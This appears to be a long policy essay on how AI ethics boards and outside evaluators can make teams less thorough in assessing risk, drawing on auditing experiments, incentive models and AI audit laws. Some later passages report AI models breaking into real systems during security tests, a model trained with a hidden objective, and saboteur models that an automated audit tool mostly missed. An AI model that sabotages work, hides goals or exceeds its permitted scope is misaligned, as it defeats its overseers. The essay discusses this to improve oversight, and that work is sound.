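Such details matter more as companies bring in more outside reviewers. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred people, asks evaluators who work inside AI companies to be transparent about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms of the evaluation.

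A team learns very little from the word "evaluator" alone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but the company is creating three levels of access. UA.News reports that SecureBio is at the lowest level, where it does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, though it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

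The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 are narrower still, but at least their limits are public. METR's first assessment covers less than METR had proposed. It looks only at misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far with reinforcement learning. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI should tell its staff this, because many people would expect an outside evaluator to check it. Apollo has promised to include in its reports the questions it couldn't assess.

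Internal reviews have limits that are easier to miss. As of 2025, Google DeepMind planned for bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. A team whose model stays just below the threshold shouldn't count on that review, even though the team and the council are part of the same company.

No common format for such statements exists yet. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for AI safety by early 2027. That body could provide a common format.

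### A sample scope statement

The team needs to know the board's limits before it begins. A note attached to the final approval may inform other readers, but it comes too late to make the team test nine more languages. The board in the example could send this at the start of each assessment:

> We will spend about 16 hours on your release. We will write our own list of hazards and compare it with yours, read your report, and examine the raw results of two tests that we pick at random after you submit it. We will not repeat your other tests, look at the training data or assess how employees use the model. If you skip a test, it is safest to assume that nobody will find the problems it would have revealed before the public does. Maria Lopez owns this assessment, and every hazard in it needs its own named owner. We will return the report if any hazard lacks an owner, a rating or a link to results,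 which may change the release date. If we raise no objection, we have found no serious problem in the parts we examined. That does not replace your judgement or make us responsible for your tests. Our finding no longer applies if you change the model, its tools, its users or its languages.

After the review, the board should add which tests it examined, which hazards on its own list were missing from the team's, and anything it had planned to do but didn't. "No objection" is better than "approved" for a check this short, because "approved" implies that the board has shown the model to be safe.

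Here is a bad statement for the same review:

> The Ethics Board has comprehensively reviewed the risk assessment and is satisfied that the model meets our high ethical standards. Teams remain responsible for complying with all applicable policies.

A board could sign this statement after reading only the summary. An engineer might reasonably think that "comprehensive" includes the twelve languages. Because the statement has no date and doesn't define the model, she might still think so after the next update. The last sentence doesn't give anyone a task, even though it looks like a safeguard.

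The good statement also has a weakness, because teams that only want to pass the review learn from it what they can safely leave out, apart from the two tests they can't predict.

### Does telling people help?

The best available test comes from financial auditing. It is indirect evidence about ethics boards because it concerns reliance on last year's ratings, not on a later reviewer. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, asked 111 junior auditors from several firms to rate 19 risks at an imaginary client on a scale from 1 to 5. Since the previous year, eight risks had increased, six had decreased and five had stayed the same. Half of the auditors received a form with last year's ratings and evidence already filled in. The others received a blank form and could look up last year's form in a separate file.

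About half of each group also read a message in which their firm asked them to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct" and not to worry about the exact number. The firm explained that raising a rating when a risk had increased would make the audit more likely to detect serious errors, and that lowering one when a risk had decreased would save hours.

| Average number correct | No message | Message |
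|---|---|---|
| Changed risks (of 14), ratings filled in | 7.39 | 9.26 |
| Changed risks (of 14), blank form | 9.82 | 10.11 |
| Unchanged risks (of 5), ratings filled in | 4.57 | 4.48 |
| Unchanged risks (of 5), blank form | 3.14 | 3.89 |

Without the message, auditors with a filled-in form noticed 53% of the changes, and those with a blank form noticed 70%. The message raised the figure for auditors with a filled-in form to 66%. It didn't make auditors change ratings that should have stayed the same, a side effect Bonner and Majors had considered possible.

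The evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the message removed all the harm done by the filled-in forms. The gap between the two forms shrank from 2.43 risks to 0.85, but the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of −0.6 to 2.3 for the remaining gap, so most of the original gap could still be there. The test of whether the message helped more with filled-in forms than with blank ones was only marginally significant (p = 0.063, one-sided), and a two-sided test would give about 0.13. There is stronger evidence that auditors with filled-in forms did better with the message than without it (p = 0.006, also one-sided).

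Besides stating an expectation, the message made the task easier by telling the auditors that the exact number mattered less. The experimenters then scored them on direction alone, so part of the improvement may have come from auditors concentrating on what the experimenters measured. There is no equally simple way to make the task easier for a team that has to decide whether to spend ten days on tests.

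Even so, the experiment offers some guidance on wording. In an earlier study, Bonner, Majors and a colleague reminded auditors that knowledge from previous audits was not sufficient and that they should be sceptical. The reminder failed, with or without an example from the task. Bonner and Majors think people keep a filled-in rating partly because they infer that the firm finds it acceptable, partly because they expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by doing nothing, and partly because keeping the rating takes less thought. The successful message addressed all three reasons. It seemed to help most among auditors who felt it was acceptable to keep the old rating when uncertain, though this result too was only marginally significant.

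A team could similarly infer from the existence of a board that the company accepts a thinner assessment because someone will look at it later. Telling teams that they "remain responsible" is much like the general reminder that failed. The board has a better chance of preventing this if it names the task, says who won't do it and explains what happens if nobody does. Repeating this message would also be sensible, since a quarter of participants answered wrongly when asked whether their firm had told them to focus on direction, even though they had just completed the task.

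Like the auditors who used filled-in forms, a team that edits a copy of its last risk report will probably miss some of what has changed, whatever the board does. But auditors who used blank forms made more mistakes about risks that had not changed. One compromise is for the team to rate each hazard from scratch and then explain every difference from the previous report.

Financial regulators have tried to reduce reliance on credit ratings across the financial industry. Before the 2008 crisis, many investors bought securities because a rating agency had graded them highly, without doing much analysis of their own. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, published principles for ending this mechanical reliance. Since 2013, EU law has required banks, insurers and investment funds to make their own assessments of credit risk. The FSB's 2014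 review found that progress was uneven and that alternatives to the ratings were hard to find.

The regulators told firms to make their own judgments and also set out to remove references to ratings from regulatory rules, since a firm has little reason to do its own analysis if the rules accept someone else's rating. An AI company should look for the same problem in its release procedure. If the checklist has a box for the ethics board's approval but none for the number of languages tested, teams will follow the checklist more than any statement of what the board does not check.

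## Setting incentives so that teams keep assessing risks thoroughly

Even a team that understands exactly what its board will check may leave out nine languages, because the team may face no consequences for a flaw that the board catches. To change that, the company has to impose consequences when the board finds a flaw that the team should have found, ideally as serious as those for a flaw that reaches the public.

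No team finds every flaw, so it is hard to judge which ones a team should have found. A team that expects to be penalized for every flaw the board learns about will keep some from the board. A company should therefore start with mild consequences and add harsher ones only where those fail.

### Feedback and returned reports

The mildest incentive is individual feedback. After each review, the board tells the owners of the hazards it examined what it found and how they could have found it first. In the monitoring experiments, expecting someone to look at their individual records was enough to stop people loafing. Feedback like this works only if the test logs show who ran each test.

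In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors reviewed a colleague's search for bills that a client owed but had not recorded, and the researchers had planted errors in the work. Reviewers who expected to work with the colleague again the next year wrote more comments that would help that person improve, such as probing questions instead of requests for corrections. This suggests that the same board members should follow a team from one release to the next. Reviewers who coached more took longer but also found more of the errors. This doesn't show that coaching improves detection, because diligent reviewers may both coach more and find more errors. The seniors also felt closer to colleagues from their own office and coached them more, which may put a board of outsiders at a disadvantage.

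Feedback fails when it has no consequences. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, asked experienced American auditors to plan their hours across several clients. The partner who leads an audit must hand the client over after five years, and the successor can then read the outgoing partner's files. The auditors planned less work for their last year with a client, although supporters of the rule had expected the prospect of a successor reading the files to make partners more careful that year. A high chance of inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, offset the drop. Unlike a successor, who can only think badly of the outgoing partner, the PCAOB can fine and discipline auditors.

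Outgoing partners had other reasons to cut back, such as preparing for their next client, so Winn's experiment does not isolate the effect of a review without consequences. It still points to people an AI company should watch, such as engineers who will move to another project before the board reports and so have little to gain from its feedback.

A board can also return an incomplete report, which delays the release. This incentive is stronger than it looks because the board can apply it reliably. Even a board that catches only one in ten of the flaws a team misses can notice nearly every empty field on a form. A team that skips nine languages and has to test them after its report is returned saves no work and loses several days.

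The delay also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as customers and colleagues who planned around the date. They will put pressure on the board, and if an executive overrules the first return, every team will learn that the board can't enforce a delay. Teams may also run superficial tests that technically meet the requirement, so the random checks of raw results are still needed.

### Signatures, promotion and pay

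The company could ask one person to sign a statement about the assessment. Maria Lopez, the owner in the sample scope statement, might sign "I have read the raw results for all twelve languages, and I know of no serious flaw that this report leaves out." After a failure, she could not defend herself, as British bankers did, by claiming that everyone had decided together.

Lopez would need several days to read the results and the power to delay the release. Without that power, she would be blamed for a decision someone else made. One signature also tends to lead to others. If each of the eight engineers signs for one part and Lopez signs because they have, people may rely on her signature as another second check. QinetiQ signed off work on the Nimrod without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Signers should therefore state what they personally examined.

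Promotion and pay affect people more strongly. Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* cites a survey in which American auditors reported that bad PCAOB inspection results hurt their pay, promotion prospects and reputation. An AI company could have managers consider the quality of risk assessments in annual reviews.

A company should not pay people by the number of flaws the board finds. Suppose one team assesses a powerful new model with ten serious flaws and finds eight, while another assesses a minor update with two and finds only one. The first team was more thorough, but it leaves more flaws for the board to find. A bonus based on this count would punish the better team, and good engineers would avoid the riskiest models. The counts would also depend mostly on luck, because a board doing a sanity check finds so few flaws in a year. Managers can judge teams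 more fairly by whether they ran the tests they had promised and spoke up about problems.

There is little public evidence of how AI companies tie pay or promotion to thorough risk assessment. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. That rewards executives for meeting milestones, but it leaves open whether an engineer who reports a flaw shortly before a launch helps or harms her career.

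### Personal liability

Regulators can also punish individuals. According to Bhaskar, the PCAOB can fine a person up to $100,000 for unintentional negligence and up to $750,000 for intentional negligence, and can bar them from auditing public companies.

The commission that complained of executives' "blindfolds" also called for more personal responsibility, and in 2016 Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

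In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, a large majority of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving people's behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and even sincere people can be wrong about effort. Winn's auditors said that partners would work slightly harder in their last year with a client, although they had just planned to do less themselves. Surveys and interviews can't establish whether bank managers now find more risks than they would have without the regime, which is the outcome that matters for an ethics board.

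In 2023 the same regulator fined TSB Bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after the bank's move to a new computer platform locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. A supplier ran the platform, and the regulator found that Abarca had not obtained sufficient assurance that it was ready. A manager under this regime therefore cannot count on being excused because someone else vouched for the work. But we cannot tell from one fine how other managers responded to it.

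Personal liability has serious drawbacks for an AI company. Capable people may refuse the job, and those who accept may spend their time on records that would protect them in a dispute. Above all, liability gives people a strong reason not to write down what they know.

### When punishment teaches teams to hide flaws

The team described earlier is deciding whether to spend ten days testing nine more languages, which has a 30% chance of revealing a serious flaw. Repairing the flaw before the release takes another ten days, whoever finds it. If the flaw reaches the public, the team loses the equivalent of 50 days. The team believes the board would catch the flaw half the time.

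The team can skip the tests, run them and report what it finds, or run them and hide what it finds. The table shows the average number of days the team loses with each choice, under three rules for what happens when the board learns of a flaw.

| Rule | Skip the tests | Test and report | Test and hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| Penalty of 40 days for every flaw | 15 | 25 | 25 |
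| Penalty of 40 days if the team missed it, 90 if the team hid it, none if the team reported it | 15 | 13 | 32.5 |

With no penalty, the team skips the tests because it counts on the board. Punishing every flaw doesn't help. It makes skipping the tests worse for the team, but it makes reporting a flaw even worse, so the team does best not to test. A team that has already tested and found a flaw gains nothing by reporting it, and with a penalty above 40 days it would do better to keep quiet. The team runs the tests and reports the result only under the last rule.

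A company could put that rule to its teams like this:

> List every serious flaw you know of, fixed or not, with the test that revealed it. We will not hold a flaw on this list against you, though you still have to repair it or explain why the release can go ahead. If someone later finds a serious flaw that is not on your list, it will count against you in your next review only if two engineers from another team decide that the tests in your agreed plan would have revealed it. It will then count as heavily as a flaw that reached the public. Hiding a flaw you know about is misconduct.

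Suppose the safety filter fails in Polish, one of the nine languages. If the team tested Polish and listed the failure, nobody is penalised. If the plan included Polish but the team never tested it, the flaw counts against the team, even though nobody on it knew. If the filter fails only when a request mixes Polish with slang that appeared last week, the flaw does not count against the team, because no reasonable plan would have covered that.

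The case in which nobody knew matters most, because a rule that punished only concealment would reward the team for not looking for problems. Penalizing the team for skipping planned tests removes that reward. For this to work, the board has to see the plan before the work begins, because otherwise the team could remove Polish from it afterwards.

Engineers from another team should make the decision, because the board has just seen the flaw and most flaws look obvious to people who already know about them. But these engineers may be lenient if they expect to face the same judgement next month. Teams might also protect themselves with vague entries such as "the filter may be weaker in some languages". An entry should count only if the team specifies what fails, how often and under which test.

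The rule depends on escaped flaws hurting the team. Suppose the company traces only half of them back to the people responsible, and the team knows that the board does only a sanity check, which catches one flaw in ten. The team then loses about eight days on average if it skips the tests, and 13 if it tests and reports. For the flaws the board catches to make testing the better choice, each would have to set the team back more than 200 days, which no company would or should impose.

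Returning incomplete reports works much better here. Suppose the board notices missing tests nine times out of ten, and each return delays the team by five days plus the time needed to run the tests. Skipping the tests then adds about 17 days on average. Because a weak board can see missing work but usually can't see missed flaws, it should base its penalties mainly on missing work.

Employees also need a way to report a flaw that a manager has decided to hide. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous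 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Few of the flaws an ethics board deals with would be serious enough to qualify, so a company would need a broader channel of its own.

The Act partly resembles the self-reporting rule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, large developers face a fine if they don't, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. But reporting doesn't excuse a company for the harm itself, so companies have less incentive to report than under the self-reporting rule.

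### When teams work for the inspector

Incentives can also make teams thorough in the wrong places. Regulators usually inspect the audits they consider riskiest, and most audit partners in a survey that Bhaskar cites try to predict which of their audits will be inspected. Bhaskar tested how this affects clients whose audits are unlikely to be inspected.

She had 105 students play auditors for 20 rounds and analysed data from the 96 who had understood the rules. In each round they checked two clients, one with a 20% chance of having wrong accounts and the other with a 40% chance. They chose an effort level from 1 to 5 for each client, with a combined limit of 6. More effort cost more but made them more likely to receive a warning if the accounts were wrong. They then decided whether to approve the accounts.

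Half of the participants faced inspections. In any round, the riskier client had a 47.5% chance of inspection and the safer one 2.5%. Inspectors fined people for low effort, and at the end of the session the experimenter read out each person's fines to the group.

| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the riskier client | 2.54 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the safer client | 2.40 | 2.27 |
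| Approved the safer client despite a warning | 7.3% | 15.1% |

The inspections raised effort on the riskier client by a third. Effort on the safer client fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.27). However, the inspections worsened participants' judgement of the safer client. After a warning that was 90% reliable, participants approved that client's accounts about twice as often with inspections as without them. Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety, which drew people's attention to the client that might get them into trouble.

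That result is only marginally significant (p = 0.064), though a preliminary study with 44 participants found a larger increase, from 2.4% to 19.3%. Another version, with a looser limit on effort, suggested that the harm occurs mainly when people are short of time, as AI teams usually are six weeks before a release.

The fines in the experiment were small, at most 150 units, while each client paid 1,000. The extra effort always cost more than it could be expected to save, but people increased their effort anyway. Hearing their fines read out to the group may have mattered more than the money, because those who worried about this also tended to feel more anxious. Companies may therefore need much lighter penalties than they would if people cared only about money. But if embarrassment motivates people, it will also tempt them to hide flaws.

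Professional auditors seem to move effort away from real risks. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment with 182 experienced auditors. When the chance of inspection was high, they planned about seven more hours of work on the money customers owed a client, even though the chance of an error was the same. They took hours from accounts that were more likely to contain errors but less likely to be inspected.

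A team could do this easily because it knows its board. If board members always ask about computer break-ins and never about lonely users, the team will polish its work on break-ins. If the board examines only hazards rated "high", the team can avoid scrutiny by rating a hazard "medium".

The American Accounting Association's summary suggests that regulators consider more random inspections. A board could combine both approaches. Suppose the team lists 20 hazards and rates five of them high. The board could randomly pick one of the five and one of the other 15 to examine, instead of two of the five. Any particular lower-rated hazard would then have about a 7% chance of being examined in each release and a 56% chance of being examined at least once over 12 releases, so the team could no longer assume that a "medium" rating exempts a hazard from review.

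Random selection also has drawbacks. The board uses half of its sample on hazards that probably matter less. Bhaskar also warns that people may become more anxious and make worse judgments if they fear an inspection they can't prepare for. An AI team can prepare by doing all of its planned tests properly, but only if the schedule leaves time for them.

If the board makes the draw before the team submits its report, the result may also leak. Bhaskar recalls that leaders at one of the four largest accounting firms illicitly obtained confidential plans for PCAOB inspections, which led to criminal prosecutions. Within a company, the result could leak through ordinary conversation, such as when the board's secretary has lunch with the engineers.

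Inspectors also tend to find what is easy to document. Bhaskar cites estimates that about 84% of the deficiencies PCAOB inspectors report don't involve misstated accounts. Many concern problems like insufficient records. If an ethics board's complaints follow the same pattern, its teams will spend the extra hours on their records.

### Whether passing an audit reduces a company's liability

Companies can rely on outside reviewers just as teams rely on an ethics board. If a company owes less for the harm its model causes because an auditor approved the model, the company has less reason to assess it carefully. The text of each new law on AI audits shows whether the law creates this incentive.

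California's bill SB 813, as it stood in March 2025, would have given AI developers an affirmative defence against most lawsuits over injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. The defence would not have covered lawsuits alleging intentional misconduct. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning and acting". It also noted that the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

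By May the bill had become milder. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

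How much protection this gives is uncertain. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article for companies that may need legal advice, calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Even modest protection could cancel the benefit of a check. In the earlier model of effort, a sanity check lowers the share of escaped flaws from 20% to 18% if the developer bears the full cost of every flaw. If passing the check also reduces that cost by 10%, the developer does about one day less work and the share returns to 20%.

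The clause could also work against a company, because it doesn't specify whom the audit should favour. An injured person could presumably use an audit that found a problem the company never fixed. That would give companies a good reason to fix problems, but it might also tempt them to commission narrow audits that are unlikely to find any.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters reports that after the start of 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI rules must be registered. Mondaq adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and that each report must describe the audit's limits and the remedies for any deficiencies. These rules should make audits better and harder to misread, but they don't penalize developers for what auditors find.

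Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, said that industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A developer still has to assess its own system's risks first, though, or only the auditor will assess them.

Illinois requires audits but offers no such protection. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's pay may not depend on the result, and the company must publish the report with limited redactions. The Act does not change duties or remedies under other laws, and no provision makes passing an audit a defence. A developer can instead comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this option as broader than those in New York and California. A developer that chooses it but fails to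 meet the federal standard also breaks the Illinois law.

The Illinois audit has a different weakness. It checks whether a developer follows the Act and the safety framework the Act requires, but the developer chooses most of the commitments in that framework. Because breaking them can lead to a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, a company could avoid fines by making commitments that are easy to keep. The fines are also trivial for the largest developers. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of revenue, so publication of the auditor's findings may be the stronger incentive.

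On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it does not by itself reduce what a company owes to people it harms. It also sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

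All of these measures act on companies, so the eight engineers will notice a fine or a bad audit only if their employer passes the consequences on to them. The Illinois auditors could find out whether it does, because they must assess each developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for those controls have been given real power. An auditor could ask those people when they last delayed a release because a team had skipped its tests, and what happened to them afterwards.

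## Testing whether teams have begun to rely on the board

### A baseline from before the board

A company can't tell whether its teams have begun to rely on the board unless it knows how thoroughly they assessed risks without it. It should start keeping records before the board begins work, preferably before announcing it, since teams may change their habits as soon as they hear about the board. If the board already exists, the company can reconstruct some of this information from old test logs.

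If teams assess risks less thoroughly after the board starts, the decline may have causes other than reliance on the board. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of children's hospital care, reports that staff proposed 19 topics for a structured risk assessment over six months and completed only eight. They dropped the other 11 for reasons that did not involve a later reviewer: seven for lack of time, three because the person in charge saw no need, and one because the unit had no suitable process to assess.

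Comparing teams whose work the board reviews with teams whose work it doesn't helps separate the board's effect from changes that affected everyone. Suppose the reviewed teams cut their average time on risk assessment from 400 hours per release to 340, while the others go from 400 to 370. Changes that affected all teams probably account for 30 of the 60 lost hours, so at most about 30 are due to the board.

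The company also has to keep each first submission unchanged. If a team corrects its report after the board's questions and overwrites the old version, the team will later seem to have found flaws that the board found. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR also kept two reviews of the section on automated research and recommended that readers refer to the one based on the original text.

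### Four records and how they mislead

Hours spent on assessment are easy to record but can mislead. A team may log fewer because it has automated its tests, or more because it counts a week of polishing the report as assessment. A better measure is how much of the plan the team carried out, such as how many languages it tested and how many prompts it ran in each. Cymek similarly recorded how much of each image her inspectors examined as well as how long they took. But a team that knows someone is counting prompts can run hundreds of near-copies, so somebody has to read a few.

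The most informative record is who raised each serious flaw first. Suppose a company has these figures for the year before its board started and the year after:

| Serious flaws | Year before | First year with the board |
|---|---|---|
| Raised first by the team | 40 | 33 |
| Raised first by the board | – | 3 |
| Found within six months after release | 10 | 12 |

The share of known flaws that the team caught fell from 80% to 69%. The board caught three of the 15 that the team missed, which puts q at 20%, and the share of all known flaws that escaped rose from 20% to 25%. That rise could easily be due to chance. The detection rates for both the team and the board are probably too high, because the totals leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

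Both years need the same six-month limit, or the more recent one will look better only because people have had less time to find its flaws. Some flaws take more than six months to surface. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that flags dangerous content) that the company hadn't noticed earlier.

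Teams can inflate their share by listing trivial risks, so someone outside the team should decide which ones are serious. It can also be unclear who deserves credit for finding a risk. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and disclosed three. It discovered a fourth only after finding overlooked transcripts while gathering files for METR's investigation. Anthropic's own staff found the case, but they might not have looked there if no reviewer had been coming. The log should therefore record what prompted each search.

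A drop in returned submissions is also ambiguous, because it can result from better reports or a laxer board. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) describe the same difficulty in software inspection in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, where an unusually low number of defects may come from a good document or a poor inspection. They also warn that fixed thresholds tempt inspectors to find just enough defects to pass. A board with a target for returns would likewise be tempted to return just enough submissions to meet it.

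The company can also go through its release memos and count the accepted risks for which the only stated reason is that the board had no objection. A high count may only show that busy people write short memos, so it helps to ask the person who made each decision which test result they had in mind. Once staff know about the count, they may paste a standard sentence about testing into every memo.

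Surveys that ask staff whether they rely on the board are hard to get right. METR found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used a model gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. A company could likewise be right that its teams are still careful without having good evidence for it.

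### Estimating the team's detection rate from overlap

Biologists use the capture-recapture method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If the first catch has n₁ animals, the second has n₂, and m of the animals in the second catch are marked, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the team has found 24 serious flaws. The board searches without seeing the team's list and finds ten, eight of which the team had already found. The team's estimated detection rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the estimated total is 24 × 10 / 8 = 30 flaws. Since the team and the board have found 26 between them, about four remain.

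Ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from 44% to 97%. If the team had found only six of the board's ten flaws the next year, the fall could easily have been due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.63, so differences at least this large would turn up more often than not if nothing had changed. A fall from 80 of 100 to 60 of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.003. A board that finds ten flaws a year would have to pool many years of results to detect even a fall this large.

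More data would not correct the estimate's bias. Software engineers have used the method for inspections since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand and colleagues tested it on documents from two experiments at NASA. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight inspectors had checked it, working separately. The researchers formed smaller groups from these inspectors, estimated the total number of defects from the overlap in what each group's members had found, and compared each estimate with the known number. The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, the version of the method they recommend was typically 27% too low. No version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and a team and a board are only two.

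If the estimated total is too low, the team's detection rate looks too high. Suppose a system has 30 flaws and the team finds 18, or 60%. If the total is estimated at about 22, which is 27% too low, the team seems to have found 82%.

The main reason is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 50 flaws that are visible in the write-up and 50 that only raw results would reveal. The team finds 90% of the visible flaws and 30% of the hidden ones, so its true rate is 60%. The board finds 25 visible flaws and five hidden ones. On average, the team will have found 24 of those 30, so the estimate is 80%.

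Now suppose the team skips most of its language tests and finds only 10% of the hidden flaws. Its true rate falls to 50%, but the estimate falls only to 77%. If a board sees little besides the write-up, overlap will barely show the kind of decline in thoroughness that matters most.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the remaining faults. They improved it with a correction based on experience, which a company with a new board does not have. Briand and colleagues tried to correct their estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but found that this had its own theoretical limits.

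The overlap between two parties' findings can't reveal a kind of flaw that neither looked for. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams separately list what could go wrong when staff give patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Neither team listed missed doses. The researchers compared the lists with 22 incidents in the hospitals' database. Thirteen were of types the teams had identified, and seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common problem in the database. An AI company should therefore also compare its assessments with its incident records.

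Having more people search separately helps a little. If seven board members each list the hazards they expect before reading the report, the company can estimate how many hazards all seven missed. The simplest form of the jackknife, the estimator that Briand and colleagues recommend, takes the number of different hazards listed and adds 6/7 of the number that only one member named. If the members name 18 different hazards and seven of these appear on only one list, the estimated total is 24, so about six are missing from all the lists. The estimate will be too low if members share the same general worries. Outsiders with different habits are more useful. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic said one reason was that work done inside a single company can develop blind spots.

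After a release, a company can estimate the share of encounters that involve a defect nobody has seen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of defects that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. On average, the result is at least as high as the true share. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 100 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.6%, even though users had met every bug in about 89% of samples. But it weights defects by how often people meet them, so a rare catastrophic flaw would hardly affect it.

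### Planting flaws

Airports measure detection more directly. X-ray machines insert images of fake guns, knives and bombs into scans of real bags and give screeners feedback on whether they spotted them. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fakes. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

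The fakes have to look real, because screeners who notice flaws in them might start looking for artefacts instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and about a third contained visible artefacts or scenes that no terrorist would arrange. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Software engineers had a similar problem after Mills proposed in 1972 that they plant defects in programs. Briand and colleagues cite critics who argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, planted defects, like unrealistic fakes, make a detection rate look better than it is.

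In an AI risk assessment, someone could give the team a copy of the model with a safety filter that fails in Polish and see whether the team's report mentions the failure. To estimate q, the same person could alter a copy of the report, for instance by replacing "three of twelve languages" with "several languages", and send it to the board.

Anthropic planted a flaw in a model by training it with a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the team that failed had no access to the training data. Most ethics boards would also lack that access.

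A later test comes closer to an ordinary review before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tool produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally does this job then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, but the tool's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. He found clear evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the worst scores. A board that received only the summaries would probably have missed those two.

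The models in this test did not try to hide what they were doing, and the researcher knew it was a game. Planted flaws also cover only the problems that the people planting them have thought of. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found in the break-ins. It had never tested a security exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

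Small samples are also a problem. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the average fake item appeared about 375 times in a year. An AI company might manage to plant only 20 flaws. If a team finds 17 of them, its true detection rate for planted flaws could be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

Planting flaws also changes the behavior being measured, because people who know about it tend to look harder. That is one reason airports do it. The company should plant flaws at the same rate during the baseline period so that it can separate the effect of the planting from the effect of the board. It should plant them only in model copies that it never intends to release, and two people outside the team should keep a list of every planted flaw.

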